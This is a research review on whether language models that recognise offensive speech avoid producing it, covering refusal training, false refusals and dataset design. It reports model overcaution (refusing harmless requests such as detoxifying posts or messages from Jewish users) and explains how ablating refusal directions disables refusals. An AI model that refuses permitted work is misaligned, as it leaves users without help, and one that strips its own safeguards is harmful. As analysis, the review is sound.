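Suppose a model writes a draft, judges whether it is offensive, and discards it if so. How much would this help? Let b be the share of drafts that are offensive, r the share of offensive drafts that the model flags, and s the share of inoffensive drafts that it lets through. The share of the surviving drafts that are offensive is then

b(1 − r) / [b(1 − r) + (1 − b)s]

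In the 2024 test, GPT-4 correctly identified 89% of the offensive posts and 83% of the inoffensive ones. Vicuna 7B correctly identified 21% and 88%, averaged over the three prompts. The table applies these rates to 10,000 drafts, assuming for illustration that 5% are offensive.

| | GPT-4's rates | Vicuna 7B's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive drafts discarded | 445 | 105 |
| Offensive drafts kept | 55 | 395 |
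| Inoffensive drafts discarded | 1,615 | 1,140 |
| Inoffensive drafts kept | 7,885 | 8,360 |
| Offensive share of kept drafts | 0.7% | 4.5% |

Filtering drafts with GPT-4's judgements cuts the offensive share from 5% to about 0.7%. Vicuna's judgements hardly reduce it, because Vicuna flags 21% of offensive drafts but also 12% of inoffensive ones, which is little better than discarding drafts at random. This is the best case for the view that recognition matters, since a model that filtered its drafts this way would produce much less offensive speech if it recognised such speech well.

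At GPT-4's rates, nearly four fifths of the drafts the filter discarded were inoffensive. If the model replaced each discarded draft with a refusal, about one in six harmless answers would become a false refusal. It could instead write and check another draft, which would take more computing time but leave the user with an answer.

The most important assumption is that the model uses its judgement of what is offensive when it generates text. An ordinary chat model produces one token after another, and nothing in that procedure makes it check whether the text so far is offensive. A developer would have to add this check, or train the model so that its judgement affects what it writes.

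The calculation also assumes, probably too generously, that a model judges its own drafts as accurately as it judged other people's posts. A model that doesn't recognise a stereotype as offensive is more likely to write it, so its offensive drafts may be the ones it is worst at recognising. If GPT-4 caught only half of its offensive drafts, 3.1% of the remaining drafts would be offensive.

In a hostile conversation, the share of offensive drafts could be far higher than 5%. If it were 60%, about 17% of the drafts that passed GPT-4's filter would still be offensive. An operator might therefore find the filter adequate for a homework helper but useless for a chatbot that replies to angry strangers.

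### Recognising harm and producing it anyway

Several studies suggest that models often comply with requests they recognise as harmful, so an added filter may still be useful. Most of these studies concern harmful requests in general rather than offensive speech in particular.

Yang and colleagues tested this in an appendix to *Prefix Probing*, using harmful prompts from a public OpenAI dataset that includes violence, sexual content and hate speech. They first asked a model whether each prompt was unsafe. Then they gave the same model the prompt without any extra safety instruction and used a standard evaluation prompt to judge whether its answer was toxic. For about 5% of all the harmful prompts, the model labelled the prompt unsafe but still gave a toxic answer. They show results for Qwen 2.5 72B and Qwen 3 8B.

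The figure is easy to overinterpret. It is a share of all harmful prompts, including those the model failed to recognise, so the rate among recognised prompts must be at least slightly higher. In the first step, the model also had instructions to mark a message as unsafe if it could violate any safety policy, which probably produced stricter verdicts than a neutral question would have. Finally, the model judged only the user's prompts, and it might have flagged its own toxic answers if asked to judge them.

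A model may object to abuse that it has just written. In one continuation that Zhang, Mash'Al and Wu print, the model completes a vulgar insult and then declines to engage with that kind of language. One example is weak evidence, but *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports something similar in models from five families. The models' internal activity registered harmful content as they produced it, but this did not make them stop.

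Why would recognition have so little effect? Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, offer part of an answer. As a model processes a prompt, it represents each token by a long list of numbers called a hidden state. If harmful and harmless instructions produce systematically different hidden states, researchers can subtract one average from the other:

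v = average hidden state for harmful instructions − average hidden state for harmless instructions

The result is a direction. Adding some of it to a hidden state, which researchers call steering, makes the model process a harmless instruction more like a harmful one.

Zhao and colleagues examined hidden states in versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 at the last token of the user's instruction and again after the formatting that marks the end of the user's turn. At the last token of the instruction, the hidden states grouped by whether the instruction was harmful, even when the model went on to answer a harmful one or refuse a harmless one. After the formatting, they grouped by whether the model would refuse. Harmful instructions that the model accepted therefore grouped with other harmful instructions at first, and with other accepted instructions a few tokens later.

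To test whether the harmfulness and refusal directions were separate, Zhao and colleagues added a question to harmless instructions, asking whether the prompt could cause harm. The model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". Steering along the harmfulness direction changed its answer from "No" to "Certainly". Steering along the refusal direction generally left the answer at "No", although it made the model refuse harmless instructions when the question wasn't added.

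The first of these results is good evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the model's judgement. The second is harder to interpret because "No" is also a word of refusal, so pushing a model towards refusal could make it answer "No" whatever its judgement of harm. A reader of the researchers' longer account of the study raised a related doubt, that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The researchers replied that the refusal direction may have a fairly shallow effect, making words of refusal more likely without any deeper decision to decline. This fits their main claim quite well, because if refusal is partly a habit of using certain words, a model's refusals can differ from the judgement of harm that should trigger them.

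The researchers also found that retraining a model to accept harmful instructions barely changed its internal signal of harmfulness. The model followed instructions that it still appeared to recognise as harmful, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that recognising harmful content is enough to stop a model from generating it.

### Removing the ability to produce harm

Hidden states can show that a model represents harm, but they do not show which parts of the model produce harmful text. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for those parts by setting individual parameters to zero and observing what the model could no longer do. Researchers use similar reasoning when they study patients with brain injuries. If a patient loses one ability but keeps another, this suggests that the two depend on different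 parts of the brain.

They began with harmful prompts and harmful answers. For each answer, the loss L is the negative log-probability that the model gives it, so a higher loss means that the model is less likely to write the answer. The effect of setting a parameter w to zero is roughly

change in L ≈ −w × ∂L/∂w

A large increase means the parameter helps the model produce the harmful answer. Orgad and colleagues ranked the parameters by this increase, kept those that mattered for ordinary tasks, and set the other top-ranked ones to zero. They needed to remove only about 0.0005% to 0.001% of all parameters, or 40,000 to 80,000 in a model with 8 billion.

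The table shows results for two of the models. The harmfulness score runs from 0 to 1. The researchers took these measurements after preventing the models from refusing.

| | Llama 3.1 8B, before | Llama 3.1 8B, after | Qwen 2.5 14B, before | Qwen 2.5 14B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmfulness of answers | 0.55 | 0.04 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| Harmful requests the model called harmful | 99% | 100% | 99% | 90% |
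| Harmless requests the model called harmful | 2% | 32% | 0% | 8% |

After the removal, both models almost stopped producing harmful answers but could still identify nearly all harmful requests. Orgad and colleagues conclude that generating harm depends on different parameters from recognising it. The evidence mostly supports this, but "largely intact" somewhat overstates Llama's remaining ability to recognise harm, since it called about a third of harmless requests harmful. The removal also made the models more cautious in general. Llama refused 70% of harmless questions about money, up from 2%, and Qwen refused to judge 91% of requests unless the researchers prevented it from refusing.

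If the two abilities depend on different parameters, a model can recognise harm and still be fully able to produce it. Both models could do both before the researchers changed anything. The 0.55 in the table came from a Llama that recognised 99% of harmful requests, although it gave those harmful answers only when something kept it from refusing.

The researchers also tried the reverse, removing the parameters that Qwen used to detect harm. Qwen then labelled none of the harmful requests as harmful, yet it still refused 81% of them, and its harmfulness score fell from 0.17 to 0.07. Taken at face value, this contradicts the claim that a model must recognise harm to avoid producing it.

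However, the change to Qwen may simply have damaged its ability to answer "yes" more than its understanding of harm. The altered model answered "no" to almost every detection question, but its explanations of why harmful requests were harmful were nearly as good as before, scoring 4.5 compared with 5.0. If that is what happened, the experiment supports the weaker criticism of the second premise, that a model can fail a labelling test and still distinguish harmful from harmless. The result may also be specific to Qwen, since Orgad and colleagues could not remove detection from Llama without also damaging its general abilities.

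Orgad and colleagues also found that the separation between harmful and ordinary abilities seems to develop during training. They compared successive versions of Olmo 3 7B, with refusals disabled and the same limit on lost accuracy in a trivia test. Removing parameters reduced harmfulness by 38.5% in the version that had finished instruction fine-tuning and by 94.1% in the version that had also gone through preference training. Preference training may therefore reorganise how a model produces harmful text, as well as teach it when to refuse. However, they could not tell whether this kind of training was the cause, because the later version had also had more training overall.

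### From harmful requests to offensive speech

A few clear exceptions are enough to refute the general claim that recognising offensive speech stops a model from generating it, and studies of harmful requests provide them. These studies do not show how often a model will write something offensive that it could have recognised, and for several reasons their numbers may not apply to offensive speech.

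In these studies, the user usually asks for something harmful, and the model can recognise this before it writes anything. When the user asks for something harmless, such as a short biography, the model would have to judge its own text as it wrote it. Chua and colleagues' finding about internal activity during generation is more relevant to this case than Yang and colleagues' 5% figure, which depends on judgements of the prompt.

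Models may also represent offensiveness differently from other kinds of harm. Zhao and colleagues found that the harmfulness direction can vary between categories of risk, while the refusal direction is more consistent. A direction that separates instructions for making a weapon from instructions for baking bread may not separate a demeaning joke from a kind one. Orgad and colleagues found more overlap, at least in generation. When they removed parameters identified from requests about malware, answers to requests for hate speech also became substantially less harmful. So generating hate speech seems to depend partly on the same parameters as generating other harmful content.

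Their harmfulness score is a poor guide to offence in general. It is higher when an answer is willing, specific and relevant to the request, which makes sense for instructions on breaking into a house. But a vague insult can still hurt, and a polite biography can rely on a stereotype without complying with a harmful request. Removing these parameters may not make a model write warmer biographies for people called Katz.

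People also agree more readily about whether bomb-making instructions are harmful than about whether a joke is offensive. A model could recognise and avoid everything most annotators find offensive and still regularly offend a minority whose views the majority label does not reflect.

A more direct test would have the model judge its own writing. Researchers could collect its answers to ordinary requests, have people from different groups mark the offensive ones, and ask the same model in a fresh conversation to judge each answer. If the model flagged most of the answers that people had marked, its developer would need to make it act on its judgement. If it flagged few, the developer would have to improve that judgement first.

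## What refusal training teaches and where it fails

Developers usually rely on refusal training to stop a chat model from producing abuse. It works well on blatant requests but has much less effect on offensive text that nobody asked for. It can also make the model refuse harmless requests.

### From labelled prompts to refusals

Refusal training starts from requests that somebody has labelled harmful, such as a request for jokes about an ethnic minority, and annotators or another language model write a refusal for each one. *Cannot or Should Not?* (von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes 16 categories of refusal in public training data. Some cover requests the model should not help with, for example because they are illegal or invade somebody's privacy, and others cover requests it cannot help with, perhaps because it lacks the information. Requests for racist text share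 a category with requests for pornography, so offensive speech has no category of its own.

For fine-tuning on a mixture of these pairs and ordinary ones, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, write the quantity to be made small as

L = α Σ ℓ(harmful prompt, refusal) + (1 − α) Σ ℓ(harmless prompt, helpful answer)

The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the refusals get. In ordinary supervised fine-tuning, the loss for a prompt x and an answer y is

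ℓ(x, y) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

This is next-token prediction again, except that only the tokens of the answer count.

Training on preferences comes last. For each prompt x, the developer now has a chosen answer y⁺ and a rejected answer y⁻. Direct preference optimisation minimises

L = −ln σ(β [ln(p(y⁺ | x) / p₀(y⁺ | x)) − ln(p(y⁻ | x) / p₀(y⁻ | x))])

Here p₀ is the model before this stage, β is a constant that controls how far the model may move from p₀, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). Suppose a user asks for a joke mocking a minority. The chosen answer is a refusal and the rejected answer is the joke. At the start, p equals p₀, so the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training makes the refusal ten times more probable and the joke ten times less probable, the loss falls to about 0.49.

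Neither loss contains a term for whether a text is offensive. Somebody made that judgement earlier, when labelling the prompt or ranking the answers, and training only makes the chosen answer more probable. To reduce the supervised loss, a model must distinguish the prompts paired with refusals from the rest, and it can use any cue that separates them. Von Recum and colleagues formally draw a similar distinction between classifying an answer as a refusal, which requires the answer, and predicting from the prompt alone whether to refuse, which a model implicitly learns to do during training.

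Preference training can teach a model something about offence when one of two helpful answers is rude. But for harmful requests, the comparison is usually between refusing and complying, so the model learns little about how an offensive answer differs from an inoffensive one to the same request.

### Offensive answers to harmless prompts

Refusal depends on the prompt, but people are offended by the answer. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, measured how often the two differ in severity. Annotators at Microsoft wrote 1,250 prompts about hate, violence, sex and self-harm, ranging from safe to highly severe. GPT-4 answered 289 of them and GPT-5.1 the rest, with content filters off. Annotators then rated every prompt and answer separately on the same four-point scale. The table gives the results for hate.

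| | Hateful answer | Answer without hate | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful prompt | 24 | 305 | 329 |
| Prompt with no hate label | 13 | 908 | 921 |

The models gave hateful answers to 7.3% of the hateful prompts. Of all 37 hateful answers, 13 (35.1%) followed prompts with no hate label, so refusing every hateful prompt would not have prevented them.

Hateful prompts are much rarer in ordinary use than in this collection, so other prompts could account for most hateful answers. Suppose a chatbot receives 10,000 prompts, of which 100 are hateful. At the rates in the table, the hateful prompts would lead to about 7 hateful answers and the others to about 140. The figure of 140 is almost certainly too high, because more than half of the 921 prompts had a harm label in another category. But even at a tenth of that rate, the other prompts would lead to 14 hateful answers, twice as many as the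 hateful prompts would.

But annotators gave 35 of the 37 "hateful" answers the lowest severity rating above safe, and Hu and colleagues note that such answers tended to argue against hateful claims. Some may therefore mention hate without expressing it. The 35.1% shows that the prompt's label does not determine the answer's label, but it is weak evidence that GPT-4 or GPT-5.1 insults people unprompted.

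Across all four categories, 40 answers were more severe than their prompts, and 32 of these followed prompts that annotators had rated safe in every category. In one case, the prompt stated that the thumbscrew was an early modern instrument of torture, and the model described how it crushed fingers and broke bones. Most of the 32 answers were mild, and the most severe answers all followed prompts that had a harm label. Refusal training therefore targets the prompts that led to the worst answers, but it misses many of the milder harmful answers.

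A second model could check each answer before the user sees it, but answers are harder to judge than prompts. When GPT-5 rated the same texts using Microsoft's public definitions, its F1 for detecting harm was 0.866 on prompts and 0.312 on answers. For hate alone, F1 works out at about 0.89 on prompts and 0.35 on answers. The drop is partly because harmful answers were rare. If GPT-5 had kept its error rates from the prompts, its F1 on answers would have been about 0.56. The rest of the drop reflects worse detection, since GPT-5 found 92% of the harmful labels on prompts but only 48% of those on answers. Many of its errors involved educational, fictional or condemnatory text, and many others were false alarms triggered by particular words.

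Hu and colleagues also had six models answer 600 public prompts, and again 7.3% of the hateful prompts got hateful answers. But this time GPT-5 supplied all the labels, and it is unreliable at judging answers, so the matching figure adds little evidence.

On a larger scale, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, collected 41,944 pairs of prompts and answers from seven open models. The prompt's label matched the answer's label in only 50.46% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.06. Nearly all the mismatches were malicious prompts that got safe answers. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious but only 3.66% of the answers were harmful, so agreement could not have been much above 51%. The totals also imply that only about 3% of the harmful answers followed benign prompts.

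The design made this result likely. The model that labelled the answers had to decide whether each one complied with a malicious intent, and a harmless prompt has no such intent. Many of the malicious prompts were attempts to override a model's instructions, which need not involve offensive speech. Hu and colleagues could find harm after harmless prompts because their annotators rated each answer independently.

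The larger study is more informative about differences between models. At least one of the seven models gave a harmful answer to 509 of the 6,000 prompts, but all seven did so for only 18. A prompt's label is the same for every model, so it cannot be used to predict which models will answer harmfully. Blocking prompts in advance also prevents some safe answers. Mishra and colleagues trained five classifiers to predict harmful answers, and when the classifiers were given only the prompt, more than half of the cases they flagged had safe answers.

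### Degrees of offence and a yes-or-no choice

People often disagree about whether a remark is slightly or deeply offensive, and refusal is too crude a response to reflect those differences. Suppose 40% of annotators object to a request for a joke about vegetarians. To include the request in refusal training, the developer has to pair it with either a refusal or a joke. The model may then refuse such requests some of the time, but each user still gets either a refusal or the joke, when a gentler joke might have suited nearly everyone.

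Models sometimes give an answer between refusal and full compliance, though not a very useful one. Khorramrouz and Levy (2025), in *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models*, sent 800 hateful requests to Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B, changing only the target among 41 groups. They called an answer a partial refusal if it complied but added a disclaimer or raised ethical concerns. One request was for an essay on why Canadians should not have important roles at technology companies. The answer included a disclaimer about not intending to spread stereotypes, but still suggested that Canadians might struggle to assert themselves.

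The target also affected how often the models refused, even though every request was hateful. They refused most often when the request attacked Mexicans, transgender people, Jews or Muslims, and least often for groups such as Americans, French people, men and Taoists. Abuse may do more harm to a group that already faces violence, which is some reason to treat these requests differently. But when a model can only refuse or comply, a difference in degree can lead it to refuse to attack one group and write a page of abuse about another.

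Refusals can reflect context in ways that many people would accept. *Investigating Counterfactual Unfairness in LLMs towards Identities through Humor* (2026) gave five models identical requests for humour but swapped the identities of the speaker and the target. GPT-4o refused more often when a skinny person was joking about a fat person than the reverse, with an asymmetry of 43.8%. Many people would be warier of the skinny person's joke too, but that joke might have been affectionate and the fat person's cruel. A model that refuses at the outset does so before the joke's tone is clear. Grok showed no asymmetry for this pair, perhaps because it refused neither request.

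### How models represent refusal

Work by Arditi and colleagues in 2024 helps explain why refusal is so close to a yes-or-no choice. They reported that a single direction in a model's hidden states could control refusal. Removing the direction reduced refusals of harmful requests, and adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that this account was incomplete. They studied 11 kinds of refusal in three models with roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. The kinds included refusals of requests for hate speech, of requests for help with crimes, and of questions too incomplete to answer. For each kind, they computed a direction from the difference between average hidden states, as Zhao and colleagues did. The directions overlapped but were clearly different. The cosine similarity between them was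 typically between 0.4 and 0.6, whereas identical directions would have a similarity of 1.

Adding any of these directions nevertheless had much the same effect. Adding the hate speech direction made Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3 8B refuse every prompt in a test of 100 harmful and 100 harmless ones. The choice of direction mainly affected the wording. Some directions produced moral objections, while the one for incomplete questions produced short expressions of confusion. Adding a direction this strongly could hide finer differences, but the researchers describe a similar trade-off across a range of strengths, with refusals of harmful and harmless prompts rising together.

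They also tried removing directions. If r is a direction of length 1 and x is a hidden state, the altered state is

x′ = x − (x · r)r

which leaves nothing of x along r. Removing the hate speech direction by itself turned few refusals of harmful prompts into answers: 0.4% for Gemma, 6.5% for Qwen and 19.1% for Llama. Removing a direction computed from a mixture of all 11 kinds did so for between 69.5% and 87.1%. The models therefore seem to have a large shared mechanism for refusing, with smaller parts that affect the reason they give.

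*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger and colleagues, 2025) identifies several directions that control refusal independently. It also finds "concept cones", which are regions of directions that all control refusal. Two directions at right angles can still interfere with each other as the model processes a prompt, so the researchers counted directions as independent only if altering one did not affect the other. These findings are hard to reconcile with a single refusal direction, but they are compatible with several internal signals leading to the same choice between refusing and complying.

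For subtle offence, what the directions control probably matters more than how many there are. Joad and colleagues measured theirs just before the model began its answer, by comparing prompts that called for a refusal with prompts that did not. A request for a short biography contains nothing to refuse, so strengthening refusal would probably make the model refuse more of these requests without making the biographies it still wrote less prejudiced. Zhao and colleagues found that models encode harmfulness separately from refusal, and that signal might be more useful. Larger models may also have finer controls than the small ones in these experiments.

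### Why models refuse harmless requests

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) made false refusal easier to measure. It contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, along with 200 unsafe questions for contrast. The safe questions include where to buy a can of coke and why white grapes should not have children. The second has the form of a discriminatory question but is about fruit.

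Llama 2 70B refused 38% of the safe questions outright and another 21.6% in part when given its developer's original standing instructions. Without those instructions, it refused 14% outright. GPT-4 refused 6.4%. An early Mistral model refused almost none, but it also answered most of the unsafe questions. These models are now obsolete, and the test is mainly interesting for the explanation it suggested. Röttger and colleagues proposed that models were reacting to words such as "kill" regardless of the rest of the question. They could not confirm this because the training data were private.

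Xue and colleagues later tested a similar explanation by training models themselves. They took harmful requests from their training data and had GPT-4o remove only the harmful part. For example, a request for help breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became a request for help getting documents out of one legally. Before training, a version of Llama 3 that had been altered to refuse very little refused 3.6% of these harmless requests. After training on only harmful requests and refusals, it refused all of them. When the training data also included ordinary requests with helpful answers, it still refused 71% of them, and 45% of loose paraphrases that dropped many of the original details.

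The model had learned to associate refusal with filing cabinets and offices as well as with theft. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* attributes this to similarity between prompts. Each training step on a toxic prompt also raises the probability of refusing other prompts that the model processes in a similar way. Prompts that merely look toxic are especially similar to toxic ones. Even for ordinary prompts, the probability of refusal rose to about 10% in the early and middle phases of training.

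The wording of the refusals matters too. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained four base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 safety examples. They kept the requests the same but varied the answers. Some contained a stock phrase such as "Sorry, but I can't help with that request", some explained what was wrong with the request, and some did both. The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B.

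| Answers used in training | Harmful requests answered (AdvBench) | Safe questions answered (XSTest) |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal followed by reasons | 2% | 39% |
| Stock refusal only | 3% | 48% |
| Reasons only | 2% | 71% |
| Reasons that name the requested act | 4% | 80% |

Dropping the stock phrase greatly reduced false refusals. It also made the model slightly less safe: on a second set of harmful requests, the share answered rose from 2% to 6%. One plausible reason for the improvement in false refusals is that the same apology can follow any request, so the model can learn when to produce it from a few alarming words. To write a refusal that explains why counterfeiting is illegal, the model has to take account of what the user asked for.

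### Refusing to clean up hate speech

A moderator might ask a chat model to rewrite an abusive post politely so that a discussion can continue. This is an inoffensive request about an offensive post. In January 2026, *Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* tested nine models on this task with three English datasets of hateful and offensive posts. Each model received a prompt to detoxify the text while preserving its meaning.

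Refusal rates ranged from 2.7% to 32.5%, depending on the model and the dataset. They were highest on HateXplain, whose posts name social groups more often. The table gives one refusal rate for each of six models. The other columns show a category's share of refused posts divided by its share of all posts, averaged over the three datasets. A value above 1 means the model refused posts in that category disproportionately often.

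| Model | Refusal rate (dataset) | Nationality | Religion | Political ideology | Gender and sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral | 32.5% (HateXplain) | 1.24 | 1.54 | 1.45 | 0.73 |
| Mistral | 26.4% (HateXplain) | 1.94 | 1.81 | 1.42 | 0.79 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 19.4% (HateXplain) | 1.83 | 1.61 | 1.15 | 0.79 |
| GPT-4o mini | 11.8% (HateXplain) | 1.67 | 1.46 | 1.34 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 20.1% (ParaDetox) | 1.48 | 1.78 | 1.52 | 0.77 |
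| Qwen 3 30B | 2.7% (Davidson) | 1.37 | 1.33 | 1.48 | 0.90 |

All nine models disproportionately refused posts about nationality, religion and political ideology, but none did so for posts about gender and sex. A moderator using one of these models would therefore probably get more refusals on an immigration forum than on a dating forum.

The rates overstate outright refusal, because the study also counted answers that did the task but added moral advice. Another model, Phi-4, classified the answers, and it agreed fairly well with human annotators (kappa of 0.74). The study also treats every request as one the model should fulfil, which is debatable. If a post says only that a nationality should be driven out of the country, a polite version that preserves its meaning is still hateful. Such posts may be more common in the nationality and religion categories, which would explain some of the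 imbalance even if models aren't especially sensitive to those subjects.

Refusals in other languages followed a different pattern. Gemma 2 9B refused more than 40% of the Spanish posts, while GPT-4o mini refused only 0.44% of the Chinese ones. The datasets differed, so language alone may not explain the gap. But when the researchers translated the HateXplain posts into Chinese, had GPT-4o mini rewrite them and translated the results back, its refusal rate fell from 11.8% to 1.1%. The content was much the same in both languages, so the model was probably reacting to the wording in many of its English refusals. The researchers suspect that the models detect less abuse in Chinese, in which case the low refusal rate isn't evidence of better judgement.

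### Who bears the cost

These refusals mean extra work for moderators. Out of 1,000 posts like those in HateXplain, GPT-4o mini would leave about 118 to rewrite or correct by hand, and Mixtral about 325. The leftover posts also tend to be the more toxic ones, so the software is least helpful with the work moderators especially want to avoid.

Refusals can cause researchers to lose data and draw the wrong conclusions. When Röttger and colleagues used GPT-4 to classify other models' answers, it refused to classify 11 of Mistral's, which included instructions for murder and sexual assault. The researchers counted these as unsafe. If they had left them out, Mistral would have looked safer than it was, because these answers were among its worst. In the 2024 recognition test, Llama 2 13B's refusals also made it hard to tell what the model could recognise.

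People who quote abuse they have received may need help replying to it or reporting it. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) tested how models classify such quotations. MiniMax misclassified 27 of 173 texts that quoted hate speech in order to challenge it. In its explanations, it identified the words as quoted but still counted the derogatory ones against the text. These were classification errors, not refusals, but a chat model that makes the same mistake could well refuse to help someone draft a complaint.

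Models sometimes refuse a harmless request just because users mention their own identity, which burdens the people refusal training is partly meant to protect. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) audited 21 openly available models and found that Llama 3.1 8B refused 16.3% of harmless prompts that mentioned Jewish people and 11.5% of those that mentioned Latino people. In one example, a user wrote about being proud to be Jewish, and Llama 3 8B replied that it could not provide a response that might seem discriminatory.

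However, differences between groups can arise from the test itself. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, one model wrongly flagged 10.4% of harmless statements about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about other groups. Such gaps shrank towards zero when the researchers kept the wording constant and changed only the group. Al Hasan and Biswas adjusted some of their comparisons for the share of toxic prompts about each group, which is a weaker control than keeping the wording constant. Their figures show that Llama 3.1 8B refuses many prompts from users who write about being Jewish, but they don't show that the word "Jewish" causes all of those refusals.

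### The case for refusal training

Refusal training greatly reduces compliance with overt requests. The altered Llama 3 that Xue and colleagues used complied with 85.7% of the harmful requests in one test before training and 1.4% afterwards. For a similar version of Qwen 2.5, compliance fell from 90.7% to 0.5%. These figures are approximate because they come from software that searches for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", but the change is far too large to be a measurement error. In Hu and colleagues' collection, 305 of the 329 hateful prompts got answers without hate, though not all of those answers were refusals. For example, GPT-5.1 calmly offered help when a user insulted it with an ableist slur. Some newer training methods reward safe answers of this kind instead of refusals.

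Refusal training is also cheap. Kim and Kim needed only 256 safety examples to reach a compliance rate of about 2% on AdvBench. A developer with little money can afford this, whereas collecting judgements of offence from many groups of people is expensive. Refusing overt requests is useful because somebody who wants thousands of abusive messages to send to a journalist will probably ask for them directly. Refusal makes those messages harder to get, even if the model can't recognise microaggressions.

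The evidence that false refusal has declined is mixed. Al Hasan and Biswas found that Llama 3 8B refused 4.2% of XSTest's safe questions and Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.4%, compared with the 38% that Llama 2 70B refused outright in 2023. But the models differ in size, the earlier figure depended on Llama 2's standing instructions, and people classified the answers in 2023 while other models classified them in 2026. On a different test, based on statements about minority groups, false refusals rose from 6.6% for Llama 2 7B to 8.6% for Llama 3.1 8B. Developers may have reduced false refusals of well-known test questions, such as how to kill a computer process, more than those involving identity.

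Röttger and colleagues argue that some false refusal is acceptable for the sake of safety, because declining a harmless question does not obviously hurt anyone. This is persuasive when a model refuses a question about a can of coke, but less so when it refuses to help somebody report a threat. Developers may not have to accept false refusal to make a model safe. Across the 21 models in the audit, the rates of false refusal and harmful compliance had almost no correlation (r = −0.03). On one of the audit's tests, Airavata, a Hindi model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still complied with 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen 2.5 7B refused 0.8% and complied with 0.2%.

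## The data that would be needed

A dataset designed around the failures of chat models would be rather different from the labelled forum posts most researchers use. The table pairs each failure with data that could help correct it.

| Failure | Data that could help |
|---|---|
| A majority label hides who disagreed | Every annotator's answer, kept separately |
| Few annotators belong to the group a post attacks | Several annotators from the targeted group for each text |
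| Models mistake reclaimed slurs for abuse | The speaker, the audience and the preceding conversation |
| Models miss stereotypes and allusions | Implicit offence, with a note of what it implies |
| Swearing triggers false alarms | Inoffensive texts that contain profanity |
| Verdicts change from one language to another | Texts in many languages, with labels from native speakers |
| Harmless prompts can lead to offensive answers | Labels on models' own answers |

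Each annotator's separate answers are the easiest data to provide, because researchers who use several annotators already have them and need only publish them. Information about the annotators is scarcer, although Xu and Jurgens report that researchers have recently released more data of this kind.

Group membership is also only a rough guide to what an annotator knows about abuse. *ToxiREX* (2026), a multilingual dataset of toxicity in context, records how much abuse each annotator has personally received. Of its 17 annotators, most of whom were students, 11 reported none and two reported extensive experience. A dataset can therefore cover several languages and still contain few judgements from people who are often targeted.

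Context is harder to add after the data has been collected. For *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues collected German comments from the TikTok accounts of six political parties, but TikTok's research interface did not provide the videos being commented on. One comment combined a saying about taking people as they are with the word "Leitkultur", a charged term for the idea that immigrants should adopt the dominant culture, and an emoji that suggested sarcasm. The writer could have been mocking either tolerance or the demand to assimilate, and the video might have shown which.

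Translating an English dataset is a cheap way to cover more languages, but the result will lack allusions specific to other countries. RTP-LX, a set of prompts in 28 languages, uses a better approach. People adapted the prompts to each language instead of translating them literally, and native speakers labelled harms including microaggressions.

Models' own answers need labels because they contain different kinds of offensive content than forum posts do. For example, the prejudice in models' biographies of people with Jewish names showed only when somebody compared many biographies, so some records should contain a batch of answers to similar prompts.

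### A specimen record

The record below is for an invented comment under a news story about a pub quiz.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Text | "Top marks for Eastmoor? Somebody must have read them the questions slowly." |
| Language | British English |
| Origin | A person's comment (for a model's answer, the model's name and the prompt) |
| Preceding text | "Eastmoor won last night's quiz by twelve points." |
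| Speaker | Captain of the losing team, from a nearby town |
| Audience | Readers of a local news page |
| Target | People from Eastmoor |
| Implied meaning | People from Eastmoor are slow-witted |
| Profanity | None |
| "Do you find this offensive?" | Ten annotators from Eastmoor: 7 yes, 3 no. Ten from elsewhere: 3 yes, 7 no |
| "Should the page remove it?" | 1 yes, 19 no |
| Contrast partner | The same words from Eastmoor's own captain |

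The table adds up the answers to save space, but the dataset would store all twenty separately, each with the annotator's ID and hometown. The overall soft label is 50%, which hides the difference between 70% in Eastmoor and 30% elsewhere. The question about removal is separate so that annotators who dislike censorship can still call the joke offensive.

The speaker field raises the same privacy problem for researchers as for platforms. Researchers can limit the field to what speakers say about themselves in public, or invent the speaker, as Davidson did with simulated posts. Invented speakers are safer and easier to control, but a dataset of only invented posts would probably miss much of what people write.

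### Contrast pairs

A contrast pair is two texts, or two settings for the same text, that differ in one feature. If Eastmoor's own captain makes the joke about slow reading, many people will hear modesty instead of contempt. The wording is identical, so if a model rates both versions the same, its rating doesn't reflect who is speaking.

Pairs can also separate hostility from swearing. Four sentences cover the combinations:

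| | No swearing | Swearing |
|---|---|---|
| Friendly | "Eastmoor played well tonight." | "Eastmoor played bloody well tonight." |
| Hostile | "Eastmoor people are too slow for quizzes." | "Eastmoor people are too bloody slow for quizzes." |

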